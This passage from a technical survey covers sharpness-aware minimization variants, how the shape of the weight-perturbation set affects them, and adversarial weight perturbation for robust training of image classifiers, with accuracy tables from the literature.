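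Danskin's theorem supports this choice of target. When the worst point in the ball is unique and lies on the surface, moving directly away from it descends the exact gradient of the worst-case loss.

Their proposition concerns a single ascent step. Let g₀ be the gradient at the original weights w, and g₁ the gradient at w + ρg₀/‖g₀‖. It assumes that:

- the loss is twice continuously differentiable and a second-order expansion at w describes it;
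- g₀ is not zero, and g₁ is not parallel to it;
- the Hessian at w is positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction.

Then, for every distance r above some threshold,

L(w + r g₁/‖g₁‖) > L(w + r g₀/‖g₀‖)

and some mixture αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀ points to a still higher loss at that distance. The proof relies on curvature. The Hessian stretches g₀ most along the sharpest directions, so g₁ leans towards them, and far enough from w the curvature term outweighs the slope.

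The earlier bowl, ½(10a² + b²), shows the effect at (0.1, 1) with ρ = 0.1. The ordinary gradient is 45° from the steep direction a, SAM's gradient is 32° from it, and the direction to the worst point in the ball is 29° from it. A step longer than about 0.036 along SAM's gradient reaches a higher loss than an equally long step along the ordinary gradient. A mixture with α of about 1.35, which extrapolates past SAM's gradient, points at the worst point.

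The assumptions are hard for a real network to meet, because it usually has many directions with almost no curvature and some that curve downwards. The distance must also be long enough for curvature to dominate but short enough for the second-order expansion to hold. Chen and Zhou support the result with plots of the loss during real training, in which SAM's gradient generally pointed closer to the high-loss region, though often inaccurately.

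The proposition does not cover multiple ascent steps. Chen and Zhou argue that the ascent path can curve, so the gradient at its end may point towards high loss from that point but not from the original weights. They demonstrate this on an artificial function of two variables. Extra steps do not always worsen the direction, however. On the bowl, splitting the ascent into two steps of 0.05 improves it slightly, from 32° to 31°.

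eXplicit Sharpness-Aware Minimization (XSAM) searches for the direction from w in which the loss is highest. It evaluates the loss at a chosen distance from w in 20 to 40 directions, which it gets by rotating between and beyond two reference directions: the direction from w to the end of the ascent path, and the direction of the gradient at that endpoint. XSAM then updates the weights in the opposite direction to the one with the highest loss, using the same step length as SAM would. The best rotation changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough, and this adds at most about 2.5% to the computation.

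With one ascent step, XSAM beat SAM in all nine combinations of three networks and three image datasets, by 0.15 to 1.0 percentage points. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 improved from 77.04% to 77.22%. XSAM has an extra setting to tune, the search distance, which may account for some of these small gains. With several steps, Chen and Zhou divided SAM's best radius equally among them and obtained these accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

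| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 80.93% | 80.91% | 80.65% |
| XSAM | 81.27% | 81.44% | 81.37% |

SAM's decline at four steps is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. SAM dropped more clearly on a longer path of three steps of 0.12 each, falling to 79.7% while XSAM stayed at 81.3%. Extra steps slightly helped SAM on this dataset in Foret and colleagues' experiment but slightly hurt it in this one, so the effect seems to depend on the network and the form of the search.

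Chen and Zhou also tried adding the unit gradients from every point on the path, including the last. This moves the weights roughly away from the high-loss point the ascent was approaching, but it reached only 80.8% with two steps and 80.4% with four, slightly worse than SAM. They take this as a reason to search for the direction explicitly. The result also suggests that moving away from a nearby high-loss point is not enough by itself.

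### Why SAM tolerates a weak search

The length of the perturbation relative to the curvature may explain catastrophic overfitting better than an inaccurate search does. Inaccuracy can't be the whole reason, because SAM's search also becomes inaccurate near convergence. Experiments on inputs directly support the explanation based on length, because shortening the FGSM step prevents the collapse and raising ε brings it back. The evidence for weights is weaker. In Si and Yun's sine-wave example, SAM's step passes over a peak just as FGSM's does in the example above, but they constructed that loss for the purpose. When Li and colleagues doubled the radius ρ in real networks, accuracy fell by a point or two, and nothing like a sudden collapse appeared.

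Researchers also evaluate the two methods differently, testing adversarial training on perturbed inputs but SAM on ordinary test accuracy with unperturbed weights. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs would not reveal catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues' collapsed network classified 85.2% of the original images correctly, more than the PGD-trained network's 82.5%. A similar failure in weight space could therefore go unnoticed. But SAM reduces sharpness even by a measure that doesn't rely on its one-step search, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which fell from 78.8 to 36.2 for Chen and Zhou's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

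Sharing one perturbation across a batch might also protect SAM from collapse. A network can develop a separate response to each image's FGSM perturbation, whereas a weight perturbation affects every example at once. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the indirect evidence is against it. If sharing prevented collapse, SAM should become less reliable when fewer examples share each perturbation, but its accuracy usually improves.

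Another possible reason, also untested, is that FGSM training can reshape the surface that its attack climbs. Changing the weights changes the loss as a function of the input, so training can create a dip where the attack lands. SAM only moves the weights across a surface that the data and architecture have already fixed. SAM also omits the derivative of its perturbation from its gradient. Near a minimum, that derivative can favour weights where the one-step search misses the sharp directions. FGSM training omits almost nothing from its gradient, so its updates follow the one-step loss closely. Restoring the derivative in SAM and measuring sharpness with one ascent step and with many would show whether a comparable collapse can occur in weight space.

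## The shape of the set of allowed weight perturbations

One-step and multi-step searches both need a limit on the size of the perturbation. For inputs, a limit such as 8/255 per pixel allows the same changes to an image whatever network receives it. What a ball around the weights allows depends on how the network is parameterized, because very different weights can compute the same function.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

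Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this symmetry to argue that most measures of flatness cannot explain generalization.

The smallest example has two weights and computes b·ReLU(ax). For input x = 1, target 1 and positive a, the squared loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function, with zero loss. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue at a zero-loss point is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second.

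Balls of radius 0.1 around the two points also contain different functions. Around (1, 1), the output stays between 0.86 and 1.15, and the loss never exceeds 0.011. The ball around (10, 0.1) contains (10, 0), which outputs zero for every input, and the highest loss in the ball is 0.50.

In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α scales their gradients by 1/α and α, respectively. Curvature within each layer scales by the square of that layer's gradient factor, so a large or small enough α makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around a minimum has infinite volume whenever neither layer is zero, so all such minima are equally flat if flatness is measured by that volume.

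*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) contains a partial reply. Rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp but cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because it does not change the ratio between the curvatures of two weights in the same layer. In the two-weight example, a² + b² has no upper limit but never falls below 2. SAM also tends to find the balanced version by itself. In Si and Yun's experiment, it moved along the curve xy = 1 towards (1, 1). The ambiguity is therefore a serious problem for comparing trained networks, but it is less clearly a serious problem for training them.

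### From a ball to an ellipsoid

One remedy is to replace the ball with an ellipsoid, vᵀMv ≤ ρ², where the symmetric positive definite matrix M sets the cost of moving in each direction. To find the worst perturbation to first order, let u = M^½v. The constraint becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and the rise in the loss, g·v, becomes (M^−½g)·u. The best u has length ρ and points along M^−½g. Converting back gives

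v = ρM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

and a rise of ρ√(gᵀM⁻¹g). With M equal to the identity matrix, this is ordinary SAM. With a diagonal M, weight i can move by at most ρ/√Mᵢᵢ.

If a diagonal matrix A rescales the weights to Aw, the gradient becomes A⁻¹g. The perturbed networks stay the same if v becomes Av, which by the formula happens when M becomes A⁻¹MA⁻¹. SAM sets M to the identity matrix, which does not change with the weights, so it fails this condition.

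### Scaling by weight size or by predictions

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, scale each weight's allowance by its size. Their Adaptive SAM uses the set Σ(vᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ², so M has entries 1/wᵢ² on its diagonal and the perturbation is

vᵢ = ρwᵢ²gᵢ/√(Σⱼ wⱼ²gⱼ²)

Kwon and colleagues add 0.01 to each |wᵢ| so that weights near zero can still move, and they leave biases unscaled. In one of their toy problems, with loss |a·ReLU(b) − 0.04|, SAM with ρ = 0.05 never settled into the valley of minima when started from (0.3, 0.033), where the length of its perturbation exceeds the second weight. Adaptive SAM reached the valley from the same point for any ρ below √2.

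Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, object that a weight's size is an ad hoc guide to how much it matters. They measure distance by the change in the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small v, the average divergence is proportional to vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

F = average of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

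The average runs over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions. Fisher SAM sets M = F.

For a network with millions of weights, F is too large to store or invert. It also has no inverse if some direction, such as a rescaling, leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal, whose entries are average squared gradients. Computing a separate gradient for each example takes too long, so they square the batch's average gradient instead, giving fᵢ = gᵢ². This can be a poor substitute. If two examples have gradients 1 and −1, the average square is 1, but the square of the average is 0. They use 1/(1 + ηfᵢ) as the inverse, usually with η = 1, because it worked better than other ways of avoiding division by zero.

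The two-weight network shows the effect of each choice. At (2, 1) its output is 2 and its gradient is (1, 2). At the equivalent point (20, 0.1), the gradient is (0.1, 20). With ρ = 0.1, and leaving out Adaptive SAM's extra 0.01, the perturbations and the resulting outputs are:

| Set | v at (2, 1) | Output | v at (20, 0.1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball | (0.045, 0.089) | 2.23 | (0.0005, 0.100) | 4.00 |
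| Adaptive SAM | (0.141, 0.071) | 2.29 | (1.41, 0.0071) | 2.29 |
| Fisher, exact diagonal | (0.071, 0.035) | 2.14 | (0.71, 0.0035) | 2.14 |
| Fisher, as implemented | (0.044, 0.035) | 2.12 | (0.010, 0.0050) | 2.10 |

The exact diagonal is computed by treating the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Here it gives half of Adaptive SAM's perturbation, so a different ρ would make the two identical.

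Rescaling individual units does not affect Adaptive SAM, apart from the small effect of the added 0.01. With the full Fisher matrix, the set contains the same networks under any smooth change of coordinates, such as replacing two weights with their sum and difference. Keeping only the diagonal preserves invariance to rescaling but not to general changes of coordinates, and adding 1 to the diagonal removes the invariance to rescaling as well. *Monge SAM* (2025) notes that Fisher SAM works only for models that output probabilities. Neither Adaptive SAM nor Fisher SAM makes training as a whole invariant, since both still update the weights with an ordinary gradient, which changes under rescaling.

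Fisher SAM as implemented is probably close to ordinary SAM in a large network. The fᵢ add up to ‖g‖², so if the gradient has length 1, at most ten weights can have an fᵢ of 0.1 or more. The average fᵢ over the 36.5 million weights of WideResNet-28-10 is then about 0.00000003, and adding a number that small to 1 changes almost nothing.

### Changing the measure instead of the set

Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, offer a more general way to build measures of sharpness:

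φ(average over v of ψ(½vᵀHv))

The user chooses the distribution of directions v and the functions φ and ψ. Averaging the curvature evenly over all directions gives a multiple of the Hessian's trace, and other choices give its largest eigenvalue. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that combining enough of these averages can express any continuous function of the Hessian. This family is too broad to determine what to minimize, so they develop two measures.

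Frob-SAM targets the sum of the Hessian's squared eigenvalues, which helps where the loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. For the saddle ½(a² − b²), the eigenvalues 1 and −1 cancel in the trace, but their squares add up to 2.

Det-SAM targets the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues, because rescaling doesn't change it for the loss (ab − 1)². But the determinant is zero at every minimum of that loss, and wherever a network with more weights than constraints fits its data exactly, so it cannot rank such minima. Tahmasebi and colleagues specify in a footnote that they mean the product of the *non-zero* eigenvalues, but that product does change under rescaling, from 4 at (1, 1) to about 200 at (10, 0.1).

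### Accuracy with different sets

Kwon and colleagues found that Adaptive SAM beat SAM on all eight networks they trained on CIFAR-100, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 76.6% accuracy with Adaptive SAM and 76.4% with SAM. They also found that adaptive sharpness was better than ordinary sharpness at ranking networks by the gap between training and test performance, with a rank correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings.

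The CIFAR comparison favours Adaptive SAM because Kwon and colleagues searched a wide grid for its ρ but took SAM's values from Foret and colleagues. Kim and colleagues likewise tuned their own method, Fisher SAM, but used published settings for SAM and Adaptive SAM. In their CIFAR-100 runs, Adaptive SAM did worse than SAM on five of eight networks, while Fisher SAM matched or beat SAM on all eight.

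Two later comparisons come from researchers who had proposed neither set. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, tuned ρ for every set on a small ResNet-56 and reused the best values on larger networks. Dufort-Labbé, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization*, included SAM and Fisher SAM as baselines. These are the test accuracies for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Training recipes differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

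| Experiment | SGD | SAM | Adaptive SAM | Fisher SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | 81.56% | 83.42% | 83.68% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 83.47% | 85.60% | 85.20% | 85.60% |
| Müller and colleagues | 80.71% | 83.11% | 83.67% | 83.37% |
| Dufort-Labbé and colleagues | 82.50% | 84.83% | – | 84.71% |

Across four networks and both CIFAR datasets, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that Fisher SAM beat SAM once, tied once and did slightly worse six times. Müller and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from sets with more invariances. A second implementation of Adaptive SAM in their tests reached only 82.38%, so implementation details mattered more than the choice between the sets in the table. Their best ImageNet result for ResNet-50 was 78.1%, compared with 77.7% for both SAM and Adaptive SAM. It came from a set that scales each weight's allowed perturbation by the norm of its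 whole layer, much as adversarial weight perturbation does. This set cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers but not single units.

The choice of norm also changes the shape of the set. Foret and colleagues compared Euclidean, max-norm and random perturbations by training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The Euclidean ball gave the best accuracy, and both kinds of worst-case perturbation beat random ones. Kwon and colleagues also found that the Euclidean version of Adaptive SAM was better than the max-norm version. Müller and colleagues' results are less clear. Their max-norm version reached 83.25% on WideResNet-28-10, between the results of their two Euclidean implementations. The max norm has a natural role in attacks on inputs, but no equivalent role for weights.

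### Perturbing only the normalization layers

Which weights the adversary may change can matter more than how the set measures distance. Müller and colleagues restricted SAM's perturbation to the normalization layers, which standardize their inputs, then multiply each channel by a trainable scale and add a trainable shift. The scales and shifts made up only 0.05% of WideResNet-28-10's weights, but perturbing them alone gave 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.1% for standard SAM, which perturbs all the weights. Perturbing a random 0.05% of the weights gave 81.0%, barely better than SGD, so the small number of perturbed weights does not explain the gain.

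The gain was larger for a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, which reached 64.4% accuracy with AdamW, 66.6% with SAM, and 69.1% when SAM perturbed only the normalization layers. On ImageNet, this restriction helped with some perturbation sets and slightly hurt with the layer-scaled one.

Müller and colleagues suggest that an ordinary ball may not perturb the normalization layers enough, because the other weights use up most of the radius. When they excluded these layers from the perturbation, accuracy fell sharply with the Euclidean form of Adaptive SAM but hardly changed with the other sets. Much of Adaptive SAM's effect may therefore come from perturbing the normalization layers. With the added 0.01, it allows a normalization scale of 1 to move about 34 times as far as a convolution weight of 0.02.

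The model trained by perturbing only normalization layers was more accurate than the SAM and SGD models, which is hard to explain by flatness because it was also the sharpest of the three. Müller and colleagues measured sharpness with 20 steps of a PGD attack from AutoAttack, adapted to perturb weights instead of images. They limited each weight's change in proportion to its size and normalized the network's outputs, so neither rescaled layers nor overconfidence should distort the comparison much. At one radius, the loss rose by 0.14 for the SAM model, 0.20 for the SGD model, and 0.30 for the normalization-only model.

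### Dividing the radius among blocks

SAM already gives different parts of a network different shares of its radius. If g_b is the part of the gradient that belongs to block b, the block's perturbation has length ρ‖g_b‖/‖g‖. GEAR-SAM, the method in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, replaces this share with one based on s_b, a running average of ‖g_b‖² over recent batches:

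r_b = ρs_b/√(Σⱼ sⱼ²)

GEAR-SAM gives each block of the network its own perturbation radius, but the total length of the perturbation is still ρ. ResNet-18, for example, has six blocks: the first layer, four groups of residual layers and the classifier. For two blocks with steady gradient norms of 1 and 2, SAM's radii are 0.45ρ and 0.89ρ, while GEAR-SAM's are 0.24ρ and 0.97ρ.

GEAR-SAM reached 85.5% with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.7% for SAM, but had no advantage with the same network on CIFAR-10. GEAR-SAM gives more of the radius to parts of the network with large gradients, whereas Fisher SAM's formula gives sensitive weights less. Since both methods have reported gains over SAM, it is hard to attribute either gain to a more accurate geometry.

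### Better geometry or a better radius

Tuning probably explains most of the reported advantage of Adaptive SAM and Fisher SAM. Kim and colleagues' largest gain on CIFAR-100 was with PyramidNet-272, where Fisher SAM reached 86.9% and SAM 85.2%. They used ρ = 0.5 for Fisher SAM and 0.05 for SAM, although Foret and colleagues had chosen 0.2 in their search for a PyramidNet on that dataset. The two methods had identical accuracy with WideResNet-28-10, where both used ρ = 0.1. Fisher SAM still beat SAM by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the other six networks at equal ρ, so the radius does not explain all of its advantage in that experiment.

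The same doubt applies to GEAR-SAM. In its transfer-learning tests, GEAR-SAM used ρ = 0.2 and SAM used 0.05. One network's accuracy on flower photographs rose from 78.0% to 84.0%, but showing that the division into blocks was responsible would require a SAM run with the larger radius. With 60% of CIFAR-10's labels randomly changed, GEAR-SAM reached 87.2% and SAM 67.2%, both with ρ = 0.05, which is a poor radius for SAM under heavy label noise. When Foret and colleagues combined SAM with a label-correction method at the same noise rate, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the validation error from 47.1% to 8.7%.

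Two newer methods keep the direction of SAM's perturbation and change only its length. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) chooses the shortest perturbation that, to first order, raises the loss by a fixed amount σ, which gives v = σg/‖g‖². This perturbation gets longer as the gradient shrinks, so a small constant in the denominator keeps it finite. *One Size Does Not Fit All* argues that a fixed ρ can be too small in very sharp regions and needlessly large in flat ones.

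There is better evidence for geometry where it was not the only method tuned. On a German–English translation task, Kwon and colleagues searched the same grid for both methods, and Adaptive SAM scored 35.02 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with SAM's 34.78. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues went further and used a learned matrix U, in the role of M⁻¹, for the update as well as the perturbation:

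w ← w − ηU∇L(w + v)

On CIFAR-10, the best version improved on SAM by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for all four networks, without retuning its two components' settings. Since U also changes the direction and length of the update, part of that gain may come from better optimization rather than a better set of perturbations.

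## Adversarial weight perturbation: perturbing inputs and weights together

SAM and its variants perturb a network's weights to improve its accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds weight perturbations to adversarial training, where overfitting is far more severe than in ordinary training. Wu, Xia and Wang, who introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks for 200 epochs. By the end, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training images but only 43% on the test images. In ordinary training, the gap on unaltered images stays below 10 percentage points.

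Researchers call this failure robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network resists strong attacks, but mainly on its training images. Robust accuracy on the test images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls for the rest of training. Early stopping avoids the decline by using the weights saved at the peak, but it also discards anything useful the network learns in later epochs.

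### Plotting the loss around the weights

Wu and colleagues suspected that the gap was related to sharpness, as Keskar and colleagues had argued for ordinary training. They moved the weights a distance α along a random direction d and plotted the adversarial loss:

g(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + αd; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

They gave each convolutional filter in d the same norm as the matching filter in w so that rescaled layers would not distort the plot. They also ran a new PGD attack at every value of α.

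Two earlier studies looked for the expected link between flatness and robust generalization but did not find it. Both attacked the images once, at the original weights w, and reused those adversarial images to plot the loss at w + αd. An attack designed for w is usually weaker against w + αd, so this method tends to underestimate the loss when α ≠ 0.

The size of the error is easy to compute for a linear classifier, whose margin falls by ε‖w‖ under the worst Euclidean attack of radius ε. If the weights move from (1, 0) to (1, 1), an attack recomputed for the new weights reduces the margin by 1.41ε, while the old attack still reduces it by only ε. The curves for fixed and regenerated attacks touch at α = 0, and by Danskin's theorem they have the same slope there if the worst attack is unique. Keeping the attacks fixed therefore understates the curvature that the plot is meant to show.

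When Wu and colleagues regenerated the attacks, they found that the loss stayed flat around the weights until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap widened. They saw the same pattern with two other networks, two other datasets and Euclidean attacks. Learning rate schedules that delayed the gap until about epoch 120 or 175 also delayed the sharpening.

This correlation does not establish a cause, because a low learning rate lets a network fit its training images more closely, which could both widen the gap and sharpen the loss.

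They also compared several versions of adversarial training at the end of training. One was TRADES, which minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the original and attacked images. Every version had a flatter loss and a smaller gap than plain adversarial training, and the versions with flatter losses had smaller gaps.

Early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images. Wu and colleagues concluded that flatness improves test robustness only if training robustness is also high.

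### One objective with two adversaries

To keep the loss flat through a full training run, AWP adds a weight adversary to the adversarial training objective:

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

This objective has the same form as SAM's, but its loss already includes the attacks on the images. Wu and colleagues support it with a PAC-Bayes bound that, like Foret and colleagues', starts from random noise and then replaces it with the worst case.

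The limit on v applies to each layer l separately:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖

Typical weights differ in size from layer to layer, so a fixed limit would be too loose or too tight for some layers. The relative limit also cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers. In the two-weight network b·ReLU(ax), where each weight is a layer, the adversary with γ = 0.01 can change the output by about 2%, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

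According to Wu and colleagues, the two maximizations are not exchangeable, because each δᵢ affects one image while v affects the whole batch. Moving the search for v inside the average would give every image its own weight perturbation, as in per-example SAM. Strictly, only the position of the average matters, because an exact search over v and all the δᵢ would reach the same maximum average loss in any order.

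For each batch, the algorithm:

1. attacks the images with ten PGD steps at the current weights w;
2. computes the weight gradient on the attacked images and uses it to choose v;
3. moves the weights to w + v and computes a second gradient on the same attacked images;
4. removes v and updates the original weights with the second gradient.

To first order, the worst perturbation under the layer-wise limit is

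v_l = γ‖w_l‖ g_l/‖g_l‖

where g_l is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer l. Every layer therefore moves by its full allowance, whereas SAM moves layers with small gradients very little.

SAM roughly doubles ordinary training time, but AWP adds only about 8% to adversarial training time. This is because adversarial training with ten PGD steps already needs about 11 backward passes per batch, and AWP adds one more.

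Step 3 of the algorithm also reuses old attacks, since it evaluates the perturbed weights on images attacked at the original weights. This probably matters less here than in the plots, because v is so small. Wu and colleagues tested this by alternating between attacking the images and perturbing the weights two or three times, which improved robustness only slightly and took much longer. Using five or ten gradient steps instead of one to find v made almost no difference, as with SAM.

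### Robust and clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, AWP improved accuracy under AutoAttack for all five training methods that Wu and colleagues tried. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images:

| Training method | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 86.07% | 85.57% |
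| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 84.65% | 85.36% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 84.17% | 84.43% |
| Pre-training on extra data | 54.92% | 57.39% | 87.89% | 88.33% |
| Robust self-training | 59.53% | 60.05% | 89.69% | 88.25% |

MART emphasizes misclassified images, and robust self-training (RST) adds unlabelled images and uses an ordinary classifier to predict their labels. The first three methods used WideResNet-34-10, and the two with extra data used the smaller WideResNet-28-10.

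For ResNet-18, AWP raised last-epoch accuracy against PGD from 44.44% to 54.73%. Most of that improvement came from preventing the decline late in training, since early stopping alone reached 52.79%. When each model was taken at its best checkpoint, AWP's advantage was 2.6 percentage points. Weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation also reduced the decline, but none of them clearly beat early stopping.

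Clean accuracy fell mainly on the CIFAR datasets when models were trained against max-norm attacks. At the best checkpoints, ResNet-18 dropped from 85.6% to 82.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.3% to 54.2% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy improved on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on all three datasets with Euclidean attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because SVHN's digits are simpler than CIFAR's images and Euclidean attacks are easier to resist.

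Random weight perturbations were far less effective, as they are in SAM. They had to be about as large as the weights to flatten the loss as much as AWP did with γ = 0.005. Perturbations that large made the network hard to train and lowered its test robustness, while smaller ones hardly changed robustness.

AWP can also flatten the loss too much. Raising γ to 0.02 produced the flattest loss and the smallest gap in this experiment, but it lowered robust accuracy on both the training and test images.

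### The examples that drive overfitting

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, questioned whether tolerance to weight changes was responsible for AWP's gains. They split the attacked training images by their current loss and computed the weight perturbation v from one group at a time. Using only the low-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, while using only the high-loss images did not prevent it and made robustness worse.

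Yu and colleagues also varied the size of the weight perturbation from zero to eight times its usual value. Small perturbations improved the best robust accuracy, but large ones reduced it substantially. They concluded that robustness to weight perturbations and robustness to adversarial inputs are "not mutually beneficial", and that AWP works mainly by suppressing overfitting. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, beyond some point, more tolerance to weight changes reduces robustness to attacks on inputs. That still seriously challenges the idea that tolerating one kind of perturbation automatically helps with the other.

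*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), also led by Yu, tested the role of low-loss images more directly by removing them from training. This eliminated robust overfitting, whereas removing high-loss images did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become low after the learning rate fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network becomes more robust during training, so attacks of a fixed size become too weak for it to learn anything more from these images. The question is not fully settled, because Dong and colleagues had attributed robust overfitting to high-loss images in a study of memorization.

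The measurements in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) fit this account. By the end of plain adversarial training, more than 40% of the attacked training images had a loss below 0.5, meaning a probability above 61% for the correct class. Weight perturbations aimed at low-loss images kept the network from becoming as confident about images it had already learned, and the share was 20%.

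Plain AWP is not well suited to this task. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's raw output is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. An image with p = 0.2 therefore contributes an output gradient eight times as large as that of an image with p = 0.9. Hard images probably dominate the shared perturbation for this reason, even though the easy ones need it most.

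Robust weight perturbation (RWP), the method that Yu and colleagues proposed, uses only images with a loss of at most 1.7 on CIFAR-10. This threshold corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct class. RWP takes up to ten gradient steps, each time recalculating which images are below the threshold, and stops if none are. Early in training, when most losses are high, it perturbs the weights much less. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it gave these results:

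| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.5% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| With AWP | 85.7% | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| With RWP | 86.9% | 62.9% | 56.6% |

RWP's advantage over AWP is 4.3 percentage points against PGD but 0.8 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximizes a different loss from PGD's usual cross-entropy. The improvement therefore looks larger than it is when measured with PGD. RWP did recover the clean accuracy that AWP lost.

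PGD accuracy can be misleading here, as a method from the second of Yu's papers shows. The method raised the loss of low-loss images by multiplying it, without perturbing the weights. For ResNet-18, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 52.3% to 56.9%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.0% to 28.1%. Raising the same losses through a weight perturbation improved AutoAttack accuracy to 50.7%, and it was still 50.3% at the last epoch, compared with 42.1% for plain adversarial training. The weight perturbation therefore contributed real robustness that multiplying the loss did not.

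On WideResNet-34-10, this restricted weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.1% to 54.7%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, AWP raised it from 52.6% to 54.0%. Choosing which images determine the perturbation may therefore add about one point to AWP's gain, though the baselines come from different papers.

### AWP with extra training data

If AWP mainly reduces overfitting, it should help less when there is more data, and the results for robust self-training support this. With 500,000 additional images, AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that AWP raised accuracy by 1.3 points against PGD but lowered it by 0.6 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. In Wu and colleagues' runs, AWP had raised accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack by about 1.2 points, so even the direction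 of the effect depends on the experiment.

AWP helped more after pre-training, adding 2.5 points under AutoAttack. The extra data came before fine-tuning, so the network could still overfit to the CIFAR-10 images in that final stage. Extra data seems to replace AWP mainly when adversarial training itself includes that data.

When Wu and colleagues submitted their AWP networks to the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020, the networks ranked first both with and without additional data. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then set up *RobustBench*, a broader public leaderboard based on the same attack. In late 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) listed AWP's best CIFAR-10 model without external data in third place, at 56.17%, behind a leader at 57.14%. With external data, AWP was fourth at 60.04%, well behind the leader's 65.87%. All the models above it on both lists were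 larger networks.

Other methods also use AWP as a component. For example, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) adds stronger data augmentation to TRADES with AWP.

Generated images brought larger gains than AWP. On CIFAR-100, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 28.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP and no generated images, and 38.8% for a smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained on generated images. A much larger network reached 42.7%. These models differ in more than their data, but the gap is several times AWP's usual gain of one to three points. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that increasing model size, data and computation would eventually bring robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to 90%. On current evidence, AWP is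 mainly useful when data is limited.

### Uses in 2025–26

Recent work applies AWP well beyond its original setting. *SAFE* (2026) uses it with the layer-relative limit to train brain-computer interfaces on data that stays with each client. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) uses weight perturbations as a differentiable stand-in for quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. The weight adversary then represents a change the weights will actually undergo, unlike the adversary in SAM.

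*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a relative of AWP with a network that grows during training. Its weight-smoothing term adapts to how vulnerable each image is. On the original CIFAR-10 task, adding this term to plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 raised accuracy against PGD from 51.7% to 56.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.7% to 81.7%. Growing the network without the term gave 53.3% against PGD, and the full method gave 56.9%, so most of the gain came from the smoothing. The only attack Ye and colleagues tested was PGD, which had exaggerated the improvement from RWP.

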